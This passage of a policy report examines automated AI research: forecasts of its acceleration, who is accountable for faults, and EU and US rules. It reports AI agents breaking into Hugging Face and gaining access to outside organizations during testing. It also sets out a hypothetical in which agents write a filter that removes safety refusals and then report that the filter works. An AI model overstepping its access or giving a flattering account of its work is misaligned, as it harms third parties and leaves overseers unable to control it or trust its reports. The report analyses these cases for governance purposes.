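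| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Same ratio with fixed compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 1.22 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 | 1.84 |

At an r of 1.2, progress would accelerate at a company that could run all the experiments it needed, but slow down at one with fixed compute, which would need an r above about 1.8 to accelerate. Real companies are probably somewhere between these two cases. More efficient software reduces the compute some experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them, but a method that works in a small model still needs testing in a large one. Companies are also buying more chips, and agents that can predict results may make some experiments unnecessary.

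Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered values from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 in the middle. That range includes both a rapid explosion and a gradual slowdown.

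METR's assessment doesn't narrow the range much. It found that progress had sped up once, over about a year, while people still chose the directions and the company's computing power was growing. To estimate r, researchers would need to see how the pace changes over several doublings and how much effort went into each. The value of r could also fall as the best ideas run out, in which case an acceleration would begin and then fade.

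### From 2027 to never

CSET's workshop took place in July 2025, more than a year before METR's assessment. Participants with strong views were split between those who expected rapid progress toward highly automated research and very advanced AI and those who expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. However, CSET reports broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. It could come as a surprise, because a company might dramatically accelerate its research in secret.

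Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two.

Clark's case draws on many public benchmarks, with scores rising quickly in fixing software, reproducing papers, machine learning competitions and speeding up training code. Like Anthropic, Clark regards most AI research as incremental, but concedes that AI doesn't yet seem to invent radically new ideas. A famous move by the Go program AlphaGo was still the standard example of AI insight ten years later, and Clark had seen nothing comparable to replace it. The forecast assumes that automation can progress far without such insights.

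The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates earlier after reading METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months before, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast. The speedup came about five months sooner than in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a rapid takeoff.

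The group mainly forecasts what it calls a superhuman AI researcher. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They used several methods:

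| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to cases with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in speedup per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
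| Extending the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so the agreement between their dates is weaker than it appears. Several depend on Anthropic's data, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest influence on their forecasts. If AI's share of the acceleration is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the 1.7 figure is too high and no longer supports the earliest date. The full model also gives later dates when the group assumes the speedup was only 1.2 in May. The group couldn't determine why its earlier model had been so wrong, which is a good reason to be cautious about dates from the same model.

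Sceptics can point to earlier accelerations that came from a new technique. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a sizable fraction of their computing budgets.

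That slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. Reasoning models arrived during the earlier period that METR used for comparison, so they can't easily explain Anthropic's doubling. Some careful forecasters had underestimated the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Anthropic describes a shortage of chips or electricity as a more lasting obstacle, one that would hold back progress however good the agents become. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measurements has leveled off yet. But chip factories take years to build, and agents can't avoid that delay by writing code. In the feedback model, a fixed supply of compute can turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one.

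CSET's experts were partly right to doubt that new data would end the disagreement. METR's assessment changed several forecasts by a year or more, but Tadepalli started from the same published result, made a different assumption about experiments, and estimated a much smaller role for AI.

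## Who is answerable for a model built this way

The faster a company releases new models, the less time anyone has to find out who was responsible for a fault in the last one. Suppose a company wants to remove poor conversations from its post-training data. An engineer gives the job to an agent, which writes a filter that drops very short answers. Refusals of dangerous requests are often short, so the filter removes most of those too. A second agent finds that the remaining conversations are better on average and reports that the filter works. In the release tests, the finished model still refuses dangerous requests that are stated directly, and a manager approves it after reading a two-page summary. Three months later, a customer disguises a request slightly, and the model helps them break into a clinic's patient records.

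| Who | Could they have known? | Could they have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the filter | Yes, by counting the kinds of answer it removed | Yes, by reporting the problem or writing a better filter |
| The agent that tested the filter | Yes, by reading some of the removed conversations | Yes, by failing the filter |
| The engineer | Yes, by asking for a sample of what the filter removed | Yes, by refusing to merge the filter |
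| The manager | Not from the summary | Yes, by delaying the release |
| The company's leaders | Not about this filter, though they knew that agents make such mistakes | Yes, by requiring a check of removed data before any release |

The agents were closest to the fault, but an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. The manager could have stopped the model's release but had little reason to ask about one filter among hundreds.

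### Blame and the nearest human

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict it, so in some cases nobody meets those conditions.

The filter isn't a clear case of such a gap, because although nobody predicted the fault, an engineer could have found it in minutes by counting the refusals before and after. It is closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The traits that models pass on through lists of numbers come closer to a real gap, because nobody could have found them by reading the data. But a company that knows about this effect and still trains one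 version of a model on another's answers has chosen to take the risk.

In practice, somebody usually gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator is often blamed after an accident with an automated system, even if they had little control. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Here, the person blamed would be the engineer who merged the filter or the manager who signed the approval.

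It would be unfair to blame only the person who approved the release if the company had good reason to expect the approver to miss problems. For example, most of the testers Anthropic hired approved a dangerous command. A company that has seen such results and still relies on a quick approval is responsible for that choice.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap, including Daniel Tigard, who argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate blame from other kinds of responsibility, such as the duty to explain a decision to the public and to prevent harm.

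The most useful reply here is to separate blame from what the company owes. Perhaps nobody at the company deserves much blame for the filter, but the company can still owe the clinic an explanation and compensation, and it may have had a duty to check. The law separates the two elsewhere, since employers often have to pay for harm their staff cause at work. If companies had to answer for their AI agents' mistakes in the same way, they would also have a reason to give reviewers more time.

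### EU duties before and after release

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the company, which it calls the provider. The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* of the Act requires the provider to test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft.

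Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, so once the company sells its model in Europe, it must assess those risks even if they come from a mistake an agent made months before release.

Most of these duties depend on the company placing a model on the EU market, but one begins earlier. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen while the model is still in training.

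The legal position of the agent that wrote the filter is much less clear if the company never sells that agent. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. It separately excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. An introductory recital also exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but the European Commission (2024) explained that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

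Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research sets out how the rules might reach internal use. The argument in Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, has three steps:

1. A model that does research is normally part of a larger system, with tools and access to code and chips.
2. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
3. If a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the Act treats the model as on the market.

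On this reading, the duties begin when staff start using the model, even if no customer ever does. The second step leaves an obvious loophole, because a company could keep its research agents in California. The Act also covers some systems abroad when people use their output in the EU, but applying that rule to code inside a later model would be a new legal argument.

A company could also claim the exemption for scientific research, but Pistillo considers it narrow. It requires research to be the "sole purpose", which would rule out a model that also serves customers, and the Act treats research aimed at a product differently from scientific research.

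The Act doesn't define scientific research or product research, so Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. Using tens of thousands of agents to work on the next commercial model looks more like the second kind. The analogy is reasonable, but it isn't binding because it comes from a different law. The Commission's interpretation isn't binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

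### The EU investigations

The dispute became practical after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests partly concerned whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

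Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes two views, first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), on whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and called it a stretch to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it could once a model got out and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

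The comparison supports holding a company responsible for an escape, but it is a weak basis for preventing one. If the Act applies only after an agent gets out, a company that runs a badly isolated test breaks no rule and faces no fine unless the agent happens to escape.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This broader theory would cover the badly isolated test before anyone got hurt. It would also face the strongest legal challenge, because it comes closest to regulating research itself.

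A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the office was assessing the companies' replies. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales, but it has few people to do this work. Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

More general laws may apply to an escaped agent without any argument about the market. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hacking laws usually depend on what someone intended, so they are difficult to apply when no person chose the target.

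### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, companies must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. They also must not lie about these risks or about how well they follow their framework.

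A company has to consider the risks of its research agents even if it never releases them. But the public doesn't see these assessments. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to the bill took the internal assessments out of the public reports and made the summaries confidential. The changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By comparison, the maximum EU fine for a company with yearly sales of $10 billion would be $300 million.

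Large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less if it puts lives in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the authorities may share them with lawmakers and other agencies.

SB 53 wouldn't help the clinic much. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a single break-in falls far below that. The clinic would have to rely on ordinary lawsuits, where it would need to learn about the filter and show that the missing refusals made a difference.

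New York's RAISE Act builds on the California law. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's office when she signed it in December 2025, the act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess developers. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law was due to take effect in January 2027. A 72-hour limit for reporting incidents suits automated research better than California's 15 days, during which agents could merge thousands of changes. But the 72 hours start only when a company recognizes an incident, and the company in the example took three months to learn of its fault.

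### Who chooses the evaluator

If a manager misses a fault because of how a summary was written, a regulator who relies on the same summary will miss it too. Outside evaluators can check the evidence behind the summary, but only as far as their access allows.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must let qualified independent evaluators examine their systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists two exceptions: the company has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures.

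This is much more access than a customer gets, but only to the finished model. An evaluator might discover that the model answers disguised requests but not learn that a filter caused it. To find the cause, they would need the training data, the code and the agents' logs.

The Code does require some information about the process. Pistillo points out that signatories have to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with AI. A regulator could learn from this that agents wrote the data filters, though probably not that one of the filters was faulty.

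Under the Code, companies choose their own evaluators. The European Commission has asked experts to help it develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications, because the system's credibility depends on them. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to examine its models has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it takes no payment. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to their models and free use of them. It also gives the EU's AI Office technical help.

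METR has nevertheless published findings that companies wouldn't welcome. In its May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. But METR can't order a company to do anything. A regulator that appointed the evaluators could at least send the same evaluators back to a company that wanted different ones.

Companies also decide much of what the public can read. According to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. If something goes wrong, an investigator can compare the two versions.

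A redaction rule doesn't cover evidence that a company never put in the document. METR had no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February report, but the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In its later assessment of research speed, METR could at least tell readers about Anthropic's redactions, so they knew how much they had to take on trust.

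### Staff who object

An evaluator has to know what to ask for, while an employee may come across a problem by accident. If the engineer looked at the filter again a week after release, they might be the only person who knew what was wrong with it.

SB 53 gives legal protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who cleans training data might not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections while amending the bill, although companies often hire contractors to label data and test models.

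On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

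Outsiders can't tell which account is right because they haven't seen the evidence from the investigation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, particularly after that summer's security failures. But if staff don't know how much they may tell an outside evaluator, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator's findings will be less useful.

SB 53 probably doesn't settle the question, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Other employment laws may apply. A clearer rule would protect staff who give relevant information to an evaluator their company has engaged, and would let the evaluator receive confidential material without publishing it.

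### Tracking, limiting or stopping automated research

Most of these duties apply to a particular model or incident, but the loop continues from one model to the next. Several proposals deal with automated research directly.

The mildest option is to make companies publish regular figures on the automation of AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, warns that this automation will happen almost entirely out of public view and calls for a targeted policy to make it more transparent. In September 2026, Anthropic encouraged its competitors to share figures like its own, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article. A mandate could cover every leading company and include figures on human oversight, computing power and AI's share of the work. California's confidential reports on internal use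 already provide a channel for such figures.

The main objection is that the figures may not be very informative, because companies count different things and Anthropic relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A regulator would have to set the definitions and let auditors check a sample of the work against the agents' logs. Companies would also worry that disclosure would help rivals, though a share of work or of computing power reveals far less than a description of the methods. This proposal is the least burdensome, and the stricter ones would need much of the same information.

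Limits on computing power would go further. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, but they would find it harder to tell whether the chips are running experiments or answering customers. A limit on one model may also only move the work to another, as happened when OpenAI restricted Astra.

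Better methods would also weaken a fixed limit. Hyperdimensional cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a leading company makes its methods about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit would accomplish after one year what takes four times as much computing today, and after three years what takes 64 times as much. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to cut the limit by three quarters every year, or by more if agents sped up the research. The draft treaty therefore restricts some research as well, although research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

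Anthropic favors creating the option of a verified slowdown. It wants several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to be able to stop under the same conditions and check that the others have stopped too. The agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause under such a system whenever the other leading developers verifiably did.

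No such system exists, and Anthropic itself gives the strongest objection, which is that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its chips have many other uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind arms control treaties. Anthropic concedes that one company could pause immediately, but argues that this would mainly change which company was in front. The condition is reasonable, but it means Anthropic has promised nothing until somebody solves a very difficult problem, which it plans to work on with others.

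In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. The magazine objected that the original bill would criminalize AI already in use. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

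A narrower ban would need a precise definition of what it covers, and AI companies don't agree on one. Some companies' definitions include any help a model gives in improving models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have worked that way for years, so banning it would stop much of today's research. If the ban covered only research done without people, inspectors could check the logs for human decisions, but a company could comply by having someone approve each step. Like the manager who approved the model with the faulty filter, that person could have the power to refuse but little basis for doing so.
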